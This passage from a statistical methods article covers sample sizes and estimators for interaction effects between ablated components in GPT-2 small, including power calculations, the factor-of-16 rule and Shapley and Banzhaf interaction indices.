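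Erramilli's study of three groups of heads used the same prompts for every order, so its results can be used as a rough check of the formula. With equal numbers of prompts, the formula predicts that the order-3 interval should be 1.41 times as wide as a pair's. Under mean ablation, the order-3 interval was instead narrower, at 0.22 compared with 0.51 for the pair of name movers and negative name movers. But the order-3 interaction was also much smaller, at 0.319 compared with 1.830. Its interval extended about 35% of the estimate to each side, compared with 14% for the pair, so it was still harder to measure relative to its size.

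For a paired design, then, the total number of passes for a chosen standard error is

N = 2^k × (variance of D_i) / (standard error)²

The factor 2^k comes from the 2^k passes each prompt takes. The 4^k rule also requires the assumption that the variance of D_i is 2^k σ²(1 − r). Estimating that variance from a small trial run on the same components is better than assuming it.

Some noise is independent across conditions even when the prompts are the same. In resample ablation, if a researcher draws a new donor prompt for head A in each condition that ablates it, the variation between donors adds independent noise to the interaction. Using the same donor in all of those conditions cancels much of this variation, just as reusing the prompt does. Rounding errors are also roughly independent across passes. An order-4 interaction combines 16 passes, so its rounding error on one prompt is about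 four times that of one pass.

### The objection from factorial designs

Some statisticians deny that interactions are harder to estimate. Their argument concerns factorial experiments, which test every combination of several treatments with an equal number of measurements for each. CADIO, a group that promotes such experiments in behavioural science, says in *What is gained by using effect coding rather than dummy coding* that it is inaccurate to say that power always falls as the order rises. MRC CBU argues that main effects and interactions involve the same amount of subtraction. In an experiment with four conditions, the main effects and the interaction are each calculated by adding two conditions and subtracting the other two.

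The arithmetic behind this is correct. To analyse a factorial experiment on n components, a researcher can give each component the code +1 when it is ablated and −1 when it is intact, and then fit a regression, which expresses the metric as a weighted sum of the codes and their products. The weights are the coefficients. The coefficient for a set T of components is

β(T) = (1/2^n) × Σ (product of the codes in T) × (average metric in that condition)

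summed over all 2^n conditions. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a study of interactions in protein language models, uses this formula with the same divisor at every order. Each of the 2^n averages comes from N/2^n passes and so has variance 2^n σ²/N. Adding 2^n of them and dividing by 2^n, which divides the variance by 4^n, leaves

variance of β(T) = σ²/N

for a single component, a pair or any larger set.

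But the coefficient is a smaller quantity than the interaction. For two components, the formula gives

β(A,B) = [Y(A and B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(∅)]/4 = −I(A,B)/4

The minus sign appears because I measures drops in the metric. In general, the coefficient of order k is minus the interaction divided by 2^k, averaged over contexts if the experiment includes other components. The interaction is 2^k times as large as the coefficient, but its standard error is also 2^k times as large (2^k σ/√N instead of σ/√N). A test statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, so testing the interaction or the coefficient gives a statistic of the same size and the same power.

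The blog post *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) checks this on 4,000 simulated noisy measurements. Before noise, the outcome is 0 with neither treatment, 1 with either treatment alone and 3 with both. The author fits the data twice, once with the +1/−1 codes and once with 0/1 codes, for which the interaction coefficient is the difference of differences.

| | Estimate | Standard error | Test statistic |
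|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A, 0/1 codes | 1.032 | 0.046 | 22.6 |
| Interaction, 0/1 codes | 0.933 | 0.065 | 14.5 |
| Treatment A, +1/−1 codes | 0.749 | 0.016 | 46.5 |
| Interaction, +1/−1 codes | 0.233 | 0.016 | 14.5 |

The interaction's test statistic is 14.5 with both codes. The interaction has a larger standard error than the effect of A with 0/1 codes, and a smaller coefficient than A with +1/−1 codes. The test statistic for A rises from 22.6 with 0/1 codes to 46.5 with +1/−1 codes because its coefficient changes meaning, from the effect of A when B is absent to half the average effect of A over both states of B.

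Protein geneticists have had almost the same argument. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, warned that errors "propagate and snowball" with order when researchers calculate interactions by subtraction from one reference protein, and presented a reference-free method as more robust. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that most of the original studies had used regression instead of plain subtraction, and that regression with 0/1 codes is equivalent to Park's method for proteins with two variants per site. Park and colleagues had also found larger errors in a third method, whose coefficients were 2^k times as large, but Dupic and colleagues pointed out that the errors were larger by the same factor.

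Both groups are right about the calculation they describe. Subtraction from one reference does let errors grow with order, and a regression gives the same predictions whichever codes the researcher uses. Dupic and colleagues note, however, that the codes can affect the result in methods such as lasso and ridge regression. These methods penalise large coefficients, so rescaling the coefficients changes which ones shrink.

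### How large interactions are

The remaining disagreement is about how large interactions are relative to main effects. CADIO's claim of equal power applies to coefficients of equal size, and CADIO cautions that nobody knows whether interactions in behavioural science are as large as main effects. The blog post derives its factor of 16 by assuming that an interaction is half as large as the main effect, and acknowledges that other ratios are possible.

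Equal coefficients are a demanding condition. With two components, the average effect of A is Δ(A) + I/2, and half of that is the size of its coefficient. Setting this equal to the interaction's coefficient, I/4, gives Δ(A) = 0. In other words, A must do nothing on its own. Jones (2025), in *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, simulated such a case, with a mean of 0.5 in three conditions and 2.5 when both treatments were present. The power was 83% for each treatment and 82% for the interaction. (An update to the 2020 blog post gives means of 0, 1, 1 and 4 as a case of equal coefficients, but those produce coefficients of 1 for each treatment and 0.5 for the interaction.)

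In a neural network, Jones's case corresponds to two components that can fully replace each other, the kind of arrangement that led researchers to look for interactions, though Jones calls the case contrived and it probably is for most medical treatments.

The most systematic evidence on relative size comes from proteins, and it is mixed. Park and colleagues reanalysed 20 datasets and found that single effects explained a median of 91% of the variance, rising to 96% when pairwise interactions were added. *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography* examines 16 datasets and finds that the influence of interactions tends to decline with order, significantly in eight of them. By contrast, *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* reports interactions of order 4 or higher in all its datasets, with coefficients often at least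 as large as those for pairs. In the potassium channel above, the order-4 interaction was 19.07, while the averaged terms of orders 1 to 3 had mean sizes between 1.6 and 2.0. Its error was eight times that of a single effect, but it was still the largest of the four orders relative to its error.

Interactions can be large even when single effects explain most of the variance. In a full factorial experiment, the variance a term explains is the square of its +1/−1 coefficient, and for effects of the same size that coefficient halves with each order. A pair interaction as large as an average single effect therefore explains only a quarter as much variance, and an order-3 interaction of that size explains a sixteenth. Dupic and colleagues give an example with two sites, where the outcome is 1 if both sites have changed and 0 otherwise. Neither change alone affects the outcome, but all three coefficients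 are 1/4 in size, so the two single terms explain two-thirds of the variance. Park and colleagues also fitted a curve to account for the limited range of their measurements, which absorbs some of what would otherwise count as interaction.

The table uses the GPT-2 small ablation results from the first section to make a rough comparison between each interaction and two versions of the single effect, one measured in the intact model and the other averaged over the partner being intact and ablated. The last two columns divide the interaction's test statistic by that of each single effect, ignoring signs. They assume that all the estimates come from the same four conditions, with equal variances and equal correlations.

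| Component or group (partner) | Effect in intact model | Average effect | Interaction | Ratio to intact effect | Ratio to average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP2 (MLP1) | 0.517 | 0.625 | 0.216 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 8 backup name movers (3 name movers) | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| 118 other heads (26 circuit heads) | 1.44 | 0.18 | −2.52 | 1.2 | 7.0 |

For MLP2, the interaction is harder to detect than either version of the single effect. For the backup name movers, it is easier to detect than their effect in the intact model but harder than their average effect. The last ratio is large because the effect of the 118 other heads changes sign when the circuit is ablated, so their average effect is small.

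## Calculating how many prompts and forward passes are needed

The standard error of an average interaction is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-prompt interactions D_i and n is the number of independent prompts. Researchers can therefore work backwards from the interaction they want to detect to the number of prompts:

1. Choose the smallest interaction, I, that would matter for the research question.
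2. Run all four conditions on a pilot sample of prompts and calculate D_i for each prompt.
3. Take the standard deviation of the D_i as s.
4. Calculate the number of prompts, n = (z_significance + z_power)² × s²/I².
5. Multiply n by the number of conditions (four for a pair, 2^k for order k) to get the number of forward passes.

At a 5% significance level, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so z_significance is 1.96. If the true interaction were exactly that large, half of all estimates would fall below the threshold. For 80% of estimates to exceed it, the true interaction must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so z_power is 0.84. The true interaction I must therefore be 2.80 standard errors from zero, and solving I = 2.80 × s/√n for n gives the formula.

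With s = 0.5 and I = 0.05, n = 7.85 × (0.5/0.05)² = 785 prompts, or 3,140 forward passes for one pair. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases n to 1,051. A researcher who tests many pairs needs a significance level of 1% or stricter, and at 1% with 80% power, n is 1,168. The choice of I matters far more, since halving it quadruples the number of prompts.

*A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* (Langenberg, Janczyk and colleagues, 2022) recommends the same approach for psychology experiments in which each participant goes through every condition. In its example, the interaction is 58 milliseconds of reaction time and the standard deviation of the differences is about 85. The formula above gives 17 participants, while the tutorial's calculation gives 19 because a t test allows for the uncertainty in s. This correction adds about two participants at any sample size,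 so it only matters for very small studies.

They also warn against using the standard deviation of the metric in place of the standard deviation of the differences. For a pair, the two are equal only if the conditions have a correlation of 0.75, and for three factors only if it is 0.875. In one of their examples with three factors, this substitution gives 39 participants when the study needs 61. Ablation conditions can easily have a correlation of 0.9, and then the substitution gives 2.5 times as many prompts as needed for a pair.

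The sample size in the formula is the number of independent prompts. In the invented example with four templates, the template means had a standard deviation of 0.37. With that much variation, detecting an interaction of 0.1 would take about 105 templates, no matter how many names the researcher put into each.

### Choosing the smallest interaction that matters

No formula gives the value of I. In the IOI task, 0.05 is 1.4% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56, but about as large as the entire effect of head 10.2 in the intact model. A value that small is negligible for predicting how well the model does the task, but it matters for deciding whether head 10.2 belongs in the circuit.

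Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, object to both usual ways of choosing an effect size. Estimates from earlier studies tend to be too large, for reasons explained below. The smallest effect a researcher considers important may be larger than the true effect, so the study is likely to miss it. The second objection seems less serious for ablations. If interactions below 0.05 don't matter to the researcher, missing one does little harm, as long as nobody reports it as zero.

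### The factor of 16

A popular rule of thumb doesn't require a pilot. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman gets the 16 by multiplying two factors of four. The doubled standard error from the previous section quadruples the number of measurements needed. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which quadruples the number again.

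In ablation terms, his example is a component B with an effect of 0.45 in the intact model and 0.75 after A is ablated. B's average effect is 0.60 and the interaction is 0.30. If the two effects were 0.30 and 0.90, the interaction would equal the average effect and the factor would fall to 4. If they were 0 and 1.20, as for a backup component that has no effect until A is ablated, the factor would fall to 1.

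The rule extends to higher orders. If each additional order halves the size of the interaction and doubles its standard error, the ratio of size to standard error falls by a factor of four per order, and an interaction of order k needs 16^(k − 1) times as many passes as a single effect. The table is for a study in which 100 passes give 80% power for a single effect.

| Order | Passes for 80% power | Power with 100 passes | Average exaggeration when significant | Wrong sign when significant |
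|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 1.1 times | Almost never |
| 2 | 1,600 | 11% | 3.5 times | 4% |
| 3 | 25,600 | 5.4% | 13 times | 31% |
| 4 | 409,600 | 5.0% | 53 times | 45% |

At order 3 the test has hardly more chance of a significant result than if the interaction were zero, since 5% of tests come out significant by accident. (Gelman gives 10% for order 2, because he counts only significant results with the right sign.)

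A researcher who has measured a single effect will probably run the two missing conditions on the same prompts. That doubles the number of passes, so with equal correlations the standard error rises by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2. The power to detect an interaction half the size of the single effect is then still only 17%.

### Significant results from small studies are too large

Low power also makes significant interactions look larger than they are. Suppose the true interaction is 0.05 and s is 0.5, as in the worked example, but the researcher uses 49 prompts instead of 785. The standard error is 0.5/7 = 0.071, so an estimate is significant only if its size exceeds 0.14, which is 2.8 times the true value. The significant estimates average about 0.17 in size, or 3.5 times the true value.

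Gelman and Carlin call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power and about 1.4 at 50%. They say it becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and that wrong signs become common only below about 10%. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, from which a researcher concluded that very attractive parents have more daughters. The estimated difference was 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant estimates from that survey would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

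Gelman has since said that he wouldn't use these calculations in practice. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, expresses surprise at this remark and sees the calculations' value as mainly rhetorical. Their weakness is that they require a guess at the true effect, which nobody can check at the time. But the lower bound in the 49-prompt example follows from the significance threshold alone, and a reader can work it out for any published interaction by finding the smallest estimate that would have been significant.

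An exaggerated estimate also makes the next study too small. A researcher who plans a replication around the 0.17 would use 68 prompts. If the true interaction is 0.05, that replication has 13% power and will probably fail to detect it.

Schweizer and Köppel's *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (2025) reports that across four large replication projects in psychology and economics, 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They suspect that low power in the original studies explains the difference, but also mention that researchers who fail to find a main effect may search subgroups until they find an interaction.

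### Are interactions half as large as single effects?

The factor of 16 depends on an assumption about size that psychologists dispute. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, sort interactions by shape. According to Schweizer and Köppel, Sommet and colleagues recommend 256 participants for 80% power if the second factor reverses an effect, 1,024 if it removes the effect and 5,575 if it only weakens it. These figures also depend on assumed sizes, which Schweizer and Köppel think may be too low.

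The psychology blog Data Colada compares an interaction with the effect it changes instead of guessing the interaction's size. Suppose B has an effect in the intact model but none once A is removed, as in a chain where B passes on A's signal. The interaction is then as large as B's effect. Detecting it with the same power as B's effect alone takes twice as many measurements per condition and twice as many conditions, so four times as many measurements in total. If the number per condition stays the same, power falls from 80% to 51%. If removing A eliminates only 70% of B's effect, the total rises to eight times the number needed for B's effect alone. If removing a third component eliminates the interaction between A and B, the total is multiplied by four again, so it grows with the number of components k as 4^(k − 1) instead of 16^(k − 1).

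Baranger's *Interaction analyses* gives a reason to plan for small interactions. If an effect is important enough to study, it would be surprising to find it completely absent or reversed in an easily identified part of the population. Most factors probably make it only a little stronger or weaker. This reasoning is sensible for psychology but much less convincing for neural networks, where researchers have already found components that take over when others fail.

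For each of the eight backup name movers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the head's effect in the intact model and its interaction with the three name movers, both with 95% intervals from 1,000 pairs of prompts. They calculate each interval as the mean ± 1.96 × s/√1000, where s is the standard deviation, so s is the half-width multiplied by √1000/1.96, or 16.1. The table shows how many prompts, calculated from s, would give 80% power if the published estimates were the true values.

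| Backup head | Effect in intact model | Prompts needed | Interaction with name movers | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | +0.052 | 440 | +0.260 | 7 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 18 | +0.596 | 12 |
| 11.9 | +0.045 | 290 | +0.066 | 30 |
| 9.7 | +0.336 | 8 | +0.028 | 94 |
| 10.10 | +0.113 | 58 | −0.015 | 2,300 |

Heads 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 interact with the name movers more strongly than they act alone; the other five backups don't. For head 10.2, the interaction is five times as large as the single effect and varies less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.24 compared with 0.39. Detecting the interaction takes 28 passes (a few more with the t correction), while detecting the head's own effect takes about 880. Applying the factor of 16 would have greatly overestimated the sample needed for this interaction and greatly underestimated the sample needed for head 10.10's. The figure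 of 2,300 prompts for head 10.10 is very rough, though, because the interval for its interaction includes zero.

### The IOI pairs as pilot data

The same paper has a table of 44 pairs of single heads, which is a useful pilot for similar studies. Each pair combines one of the four S-Inhibition heads with either one of nine upstream heads or one of the two negative name movers. The interactions range from −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5, to +0.630, between head 8.6 and the negative name mover 10.7. Fourteen have magnitudes below 0.05. Every interval excludes zero, and the largest half-width is 0.032.

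That half-width implies that s is at most about 0.52 for every pair. Detecting I = 0.05 would then need at most about 850 prompts per pair, so the 1,000 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used were enough. With s at its upper limit, their largest interactions, −0.503 and +0.630, would need about 11 and 8 prompts for 80% power, including the t correction.

The weakest interaction, −0.004, is between heads 7.3 and 2.2. The previous section showed that s for this pair is below about 0.065, so detecting the interaction with 80% power takes at most about 2,000 prompts. Assuming s = 0.5, as in the worked example, would have given an estimate of about 123,000.

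Other results from the paper show how much s depends on the components. The next table keeps I at 0.05 throughout.

| Components | s | Prompts | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 7.3 and 2.2 | Below 0.065 | At most 14 | At most 56 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 (mean ablation) | 0.21 | 140 | 560 |
| Head 10.2 and the name movers | 0.24 | 180 | 720 |
| Head 11.2 and the name movers | 0.71 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
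| 26 circuit heads and 118 others | 1.3 | 5,300 | 21,200 |

The ablation method also changes s, so the pilot has to use the method planned for the main study. Between MLP1 and MLP3, mean ablation gives an interaction of −0.039 ± 0.011 and resample ablation gives −0.057 ± 0.008. Detecting the mean-ablation value takes about 160 prompts, four times as many as detecting the resample-ablation value.

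Most of the 44 interactions are smaller than the rule of 16 assumes, which is half the size of a single effect. The median ratio of the interaction to the smaller of the pair's two single effects is 0.27, and only seven of the 44 ratios exceed one half. If the interaction's standard error is twice the single effect's, a ratio of 0.27 would require about 55 times as many passes as the single effect.

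But the standard errors don't follow the rule either. If the correlations between conditions were equal, an interaction's half-width would be 1.41 times that of a single effect on the same prompts. For the interaction between heads 8.6 and 5.5, that predicts a half-width of 0.085 based on head 8.6's effect, or 0.048 based on head 5.5's. The actual half-width is at most 0.032. Detecting this interaction therefore takes at most 3.3 times as many passes as detecting the effect of head 8.6, and at most 8.2 times as many as detecting the effect of head 5.5. The rule, adjusted for the interaction's actual size, predicts 23 and 18 times as many. These heads are all part of one well-studied circuit, so the ratios may be quite different for heads picked at random.

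All these figures treat the 1,000 prompts as independent, so they could be much too low for a claim about sentences outside the IOI templates.

### How large the pilot should be

Medical researchers face the same problem when they plan a clinical trial. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* explains that small pilots measure the standard deviation imprecisely, and that if the estimate is too low, the main trial will be too small to detect the effect.

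Suppose a pilot of 20 prompts gives s = 0.5, and the D_i follow a normal distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.38 to 0.73. For I = 0.05, the main study might therefore need between about 450 and 1,670 prompts. A pilot of 100 prompts with the same s narrows this range to between about 600 and 1,060.

*Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* found in simulations that small pilots also underestimate the standard deviation on average. This bias becomes negligible above 50 participants, but the estimates still vary a lot by chance. Teare, Hayman and colleagues (2013), in *Sample size requirements for pilot randomised controlled trials with continuous outcomes*, report that a trial planned from a pilot of 70 has only about a 50% chance of reaching its intended power. This is because the pilot's estimate falls below the true standard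 deviation about half the time, which makes the main study too small, though usually not by much.

Researchers can somewhat reduce the risk of an underpowered study by planning with a value of s above the estimate. With a pilot of 50 prompts and normally distributed D_i, increasing the main study by 21% raises the chance of reaching the intended power from about 50% to 80%. In the worked example this means 950 prompts instead of 785. Running a larger pilot often takes less compute. In medicine a larger pilot requires more patients, but 100 pilot prompts for a pair of heads require only 400 forward passes.

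A small pilot can also miss an interaction that occurs on only a few prompts, such as those where a backup head affects the output. If D_i is 1 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest, the average interaction is 0.05 and the true standard deviation is 0.22. More than a third of pilots with 20 prompts would include none of the prompts where D_i is 1. In those pilots, the estimated s would be zero, and so would the number of prompts given by the formula. With 100 prompts, this happens about 0.6% of the time.

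Researchers should use a pilot to estimate s but not I. Pilot estimates of I tend to be too large when researchers follow up only the pairs that looked interesting. A search through thousands of head pairs works this way, so Baranger's warning that a pilot is "nearly guaranteed to overestimate the effect of interest" usually applies in this field. The warning is too strong for a researcher who would go ahead whatever the pilot shows, because the pilot's average is then as likely to be too low as too high.

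### Planning for the width of the interval

Instead of asking for a significant result, a researcher can ask for an interval of a chosen width. For a 95% interval of ±w, the number of prompts is

n = (1.96 × s/w)²

With s = 0.5 and w = 0.05, this gives 385 prompts, or 1,540 passes. That is about half the number needed for 80% power at I = 0.05, and an interaction of exactly 0.05 would be significant only about half the time. The 785 prompts from the power calculation give an interval of ±0.035.

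Choosing a sample size to reach a target interval width doesn't require guessing the size of the interaction, and the result is informative whatever the estimate turns out to be. If the estimate is 0.01 ± 0.02, the researcher can say that the interaction is probably no larger than 0.03, whereas reporting only "not significant" would give the reader no such bound. When a reader of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* suggested replacing significance with interval widths, Gelman replied that the argument had been about estimation all along, and that he had used the language of power because researchers understand it.

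This calculation is easier when an interval is already available, because s cancels out. The noisiest of the 44 IOI pairs has an interval of ±0.032 from 1,000 prompts. Narrowing it to ±0.01 takes 3.2² times as many prompts, or about 10,200, and about 41,000 forward passes.

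## Estimating interactions averaged over other ablations

The sample sizes so far are for interactions in an otherwise intact model. A researcher averaging over contexts (the sets of other components already ablated) also has to choose how to weight the contexts and, because there are far too many to measure them all, how to sample them.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Let n be the number of components and k the order of the interaction. For a pair, the interaction in context C is

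I(A,B | C) = Y(C,A) + Y(C,B) − Y(C,A,B) − Y(C)

and higher orders work the same way, with C ablated in every condition. Both indices are weighted averages of this quantity over all contexts. A context with c components has the weight

Shapley: 1 / [(n − k + 1) × (number of contexts with c components)]

Banzhaf: 1 / 2^(n − k)

The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight. A pair of heads has 143 possible context sizes, from 0 to 142 other heads ablated, so the intact model has a weight of 1/143. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, which is equivalent to ablating each of the other 142 heads independently with probability 1/2. About 95% of its weight falls on contexts with 60 to 82 ablated heads, and practically none on the intact model.

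The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices can differ a lot. Suppose the imaginary model had ten identical components instead of three, with any one still enough for its task. Two of the components interact only when the other eight are ablated, and the interaction is then 3. The Shapley index is 3/9 = 0.33, while the Banzhaf index is 3/256 = 0.012.

The large weight on extreme contexts can also hide an interaction. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives the example of 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because they may not get along. Treating absence as ablation, the interaction between two people is +0.1 when at least two others are present, +1.1 when one other is present, and −1.9 when nobody else is. The Shapley index weights the ten context sizes equally, so it is exactly 0. The Banzhaf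 index is +0.11, close to the value in nearly every context.

Both indices come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its players. The Shapley version is attractive because its values for single players add up to the team's total. For the 144 heads on the IOI task, they would add up to 3.68, the drop in logit difference when all heads are ablated. The interaction indices don't add up this way, which Tsai and colleagues consider a serious defect.

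Papers in this tradition list the players that are present rather than those ablated, so their pair interactions have the opposite sign from I(A,B). *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) therefore interprets a negative pair interaction as redundancy. The sign flips only for even orders, so triples have the same sign in both conventions. The weights are also the same in both, because each index gives equal weight to a context of c components and one of n − k − c components.

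### When to average over contexts

An average is useful when other components may be hiding the interaction, as in the model with ten identical components. It is also the right target for predicting the effect of ablating an arbitrary subset of heads. Tsai and colleagues show that if all masks are weighted equally, the best approximation of the metric using only single and pair terms has the Banzhaf indices as its pair terms.

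An interaction averaged over other ablations can mislead when the claim is about the intact model. In Erramilli's study of groups of IOI heads, ablating all three name movers and all eight backup name movers gave an interaction of 1.055 logits on one sentence template. But when a term for this interaction was added to a model predicting the effect of ablating random subsets, the average error fell by only 0.008 logits, compared with 0.127 for the interaction between name movers and negative name movers. Erramilli attributes the small reduction to the backup interaction being strong when both groups are almost entirely removed, which few random subsets do. The reduction was small even though the study included extra masks with at least two name movers ablated.

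### The permutation estimator

The simplest way to estimate Shapley interactions is to ablate the components in a random order:

1. Shuffle the n components.
2. Ablate them one after another in this order, leaving earlier ones ablated, and record the metric after each step. Including the intact model, this takes n + 1 forward passes.
3. For each pair A, B that is adjacent in the order, let C be the components that come before A. Step 2 has already measured Y(C), Y(C,A) and Y(C,A,B). Run one more pass for Y(C,B) and calculate I(A,B | C).
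4. Repeat with new orders, and average each pair's values over the orders in which it was adjacent.

Taking adjacent pairs from random orderings gives the Shapley weights because the number of components ahead of a pair is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 2, and all sets of a given size are equally likely to be the ones ahead.

The drawback is that most pairs aren't adjacent in a given order. A set of k components is adjacent with probability

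k! (n − k + 1)! / n!

For pairs this is 2/n. With 144 heads, a pair therefore gets a new value once in 72 orders on average, and a triple once in 3,432. (Fumagalli and colleagues write the index as an average over all orders, counting zero when the set isn't adjacent. Anyone using that formula has to divide by this probability, or the result for a pair of heads will be 72 times too small.)

One order takes 2n = 288 passes and updates 143 pairs, or about two passes per update, compared with four if each pair were measured separately in a random context. This difference only matters to a researcher who wants all 10,296 pairs, and even then one update per pair takes about 20,700 passes. For triples, two extra passes per adjacent triple complete the eight conditions, and one update of every triple takes about two million passes. A researcher who wants only a single pair needs far fewer passes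 if they skip the shuffling, draw a context size from 0 to 142, draw a context of that size, and run the four conditions.

Let τ² be the variance of a pair's interaction across contexts. With n heads, each pair has had about N/n² updates after N passes, so the variance of its estimate is n²τ²/N, or 20,736 τ²/N for the 144 heads.

### The sample-reuse estimator

Each mask puts every pair of components, A and B, into one of four conditions: neither ablated, only A, only B, or both. A sample-reuse estimator uses this to update its estimates for all pairs from each forward pass.

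The Banzhaf interaction between components A and B can be estimated from N random masks, each of which ablates every component independently with probability 1/2. The metric for each mask is multiplied by +4 if the mask ablates exactly one of A and B, and by −4 if it ablates both or neither. The estimate is the average of these products over all N masks. Each of the four combinations of A and B being ablated or intact occurs in a quarter of the masks on average, so the factor of 4 recovers the mean metric for that combination, and the signs match those in the definition of the interaction. For an interaction of order k, the factor is 2^k.

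The variance of an average of N independent terms is the variance of one term divided by N. A term's variance is its mean square minus its squared mean. Its mean square is (2^k)² times the mean squared metric, and its mean is the index, so

variance = (4^k × mean squared metric − index²) / N ≤ 4^k × mean squared metric / N

The factor of 4^k also appears in direct measurement with independent noise, but here the same N passes provide estimates of every interaction. If the mean squared metric is 4, estimating all 10,296 pairwise interactions with a standard error of 0.05 each takes at most 25,600 masks in total.

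The bound depends on the metric's mean square rather than its variance. If the metric were 2 for every mask, all interactions would be zero, but their estimates would be noisy because positive and negative terms wouldn't cancel exactly in a finite sample. Subtracting a constant from the metric removes much of this noise without changing any interaction. If the metric has a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, subtracting the mean reduces the mean square from about 4 to 0.36, and the number of masks needed from 25,600 to about 2,300.

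### Why the Shapley version is noisier

SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues describe as one of the existing methods for Shapley interactions, applies the same idea with different weights. It multiplies the metric under each mask by

± (index weight of the mask's context) / (probability of drawing the mask)

where the context is the mask without the k components of interest. A common design draws the number of ablated components uniformly from 0 to n, then a random mask of that size.

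Some multipliers are then very large. The mask that ablates only A and B has a Shapley weight of 1/143, but the researcher draws it once in 1.5 million masks, so its multiplier is 10,440. The mask that ablates everything except A and B has the same multiplier. Almost every sample contains neither mask, and when a sample does contain one, that mask dominates the estimate for the pair.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, work out what this does to the variance. For Shapley interactions of order 2 or higher, with masks drawn in this way, they prove that it is at most

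constant × (largest squared metric) × n^(k − 1) / N

where the constant depends only on k. For single effects, log n replaces n^(k − 1). They also show that the rate can't be improved in general, since a constant metric already reaches it.

Their proof gives an exact expression for the factor that multiplies the squared metric divided by N when the metric has the same size under every mask. The table lists this factor for 144 heads, next to the Banzhaf factor for half-density masks.

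| Order | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 312 |
| 3 | 64 | 11,450 |

For pairs, nearly half of the 312 comes from the two rare masks above. The factor is this large because researchers use one sample of masks for all pairs. For a single pair, they can draw masks in proportion to that pair's Shapley weights, which brings the factor back to 16. The way masks are drawn also has to suit the index, since estimating Banzhaf pair interactions from masks with uniformly drawn sizes gives a factor of 109 instead of 16.

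Comparing 312 with the permutation estimator's 20,736 τ²/N shows that the permutation estimator is more precise if the standard deviation of the interaction between contexts is below about 12% of the metric's typical size. That could easily be true of many head pairs, because this estimator works with differences in which most of the metric has already cancelled.

*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces the noise of sample reuse by grouping the masks for each pair according to which of the two components are ablated and how many others are. It averages the metric within each group, then combines the averages using the index weights. Each mask still contributes to the estimate for every pair, because it belongs to one group per pair. A constant metric no longer causes noise, provided every group contains at least one mask.

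Because the rare masks would leave some groups empty, Kolpaczki and colleagues run every mask of a given extreme size if the expected number of random draws of that size exceeds the number of such masks. With 144 heads and uniformly drawn sizes, this rule covers masks with one ablated head once the budget exceeds about 21,000 passes, and masks with two once it exceeds about 1.5 million. Running all 20,592 masks that ablate exactly two heads or all but two would be worthwhile at a much smaller budget.

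### Fitting a model first and correcting it

Thies and colleagues subtract a fitted model instead of a constant. Their method, ProxySHAP, fits an ensemble of decision trees to predict the metric from the mask, then calculates the interactions in the trees exactly, without further forward passes. It then applies sample reuse to the residuals (the real metric minus the prediction) and adds the result as a correction.

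Without the correction, the estimate is biased. A pair of components that never occurs on the same path through a tree gets an interaction of exactly zero, whatever its true value. The correction removes the bias but has the variance in the table above, with the squared residual in place of the squared metric. If the residuals are all about 0.3 in size and the researcher has 10,000 masks, the correction has a standard error of √(312 × 0.09/10,000) = 0.05 for Shapley pairs and 0.32 for triples. For triples, it would probably add more error than it removes.

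Their experiments show the same pattern. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction substantially reduced the error for pairs as the number of masks grew, but it helped less when there were more players. For higher-order interactions, it could increase the error even with a medium number of players and a large budget. For Banzhaf interactions, the benefit shrank even faster as players were added. In a test with 60 to 72 players on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the correction didn't improve the estimates and made the calculation take about ten times as long.

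Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for n < 30. With more players, they would use it only if N is much larger than n^(k − 1), which meant more than 10,000 masks for medium-sized problems in their experiments. For pairs of heads, n^(k − 1) is 144. Although 1,000 masks could count as "much larger" than that, the estimate would still be imprecise, with a standard error of 0.17 if the residuals are 0.3.

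The theorem doesn't strictly apply to ProxySHAP. The proof assumes a fixed function, but ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the trees and to estimate the correction, so the residuals depend on the masks. Thies and colleagues kept this design because it gave better estimates than splitting the masks. Over all 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier methods. The players were inputs such as table columns, words or image patches, though, and attention heads may behave differently.

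### The kernel estimator

A kernel estimator fits a weighted regression of the metric on the masks. With z_A = 1 if A is ablated and 0 otherwise, the model up to pairs is

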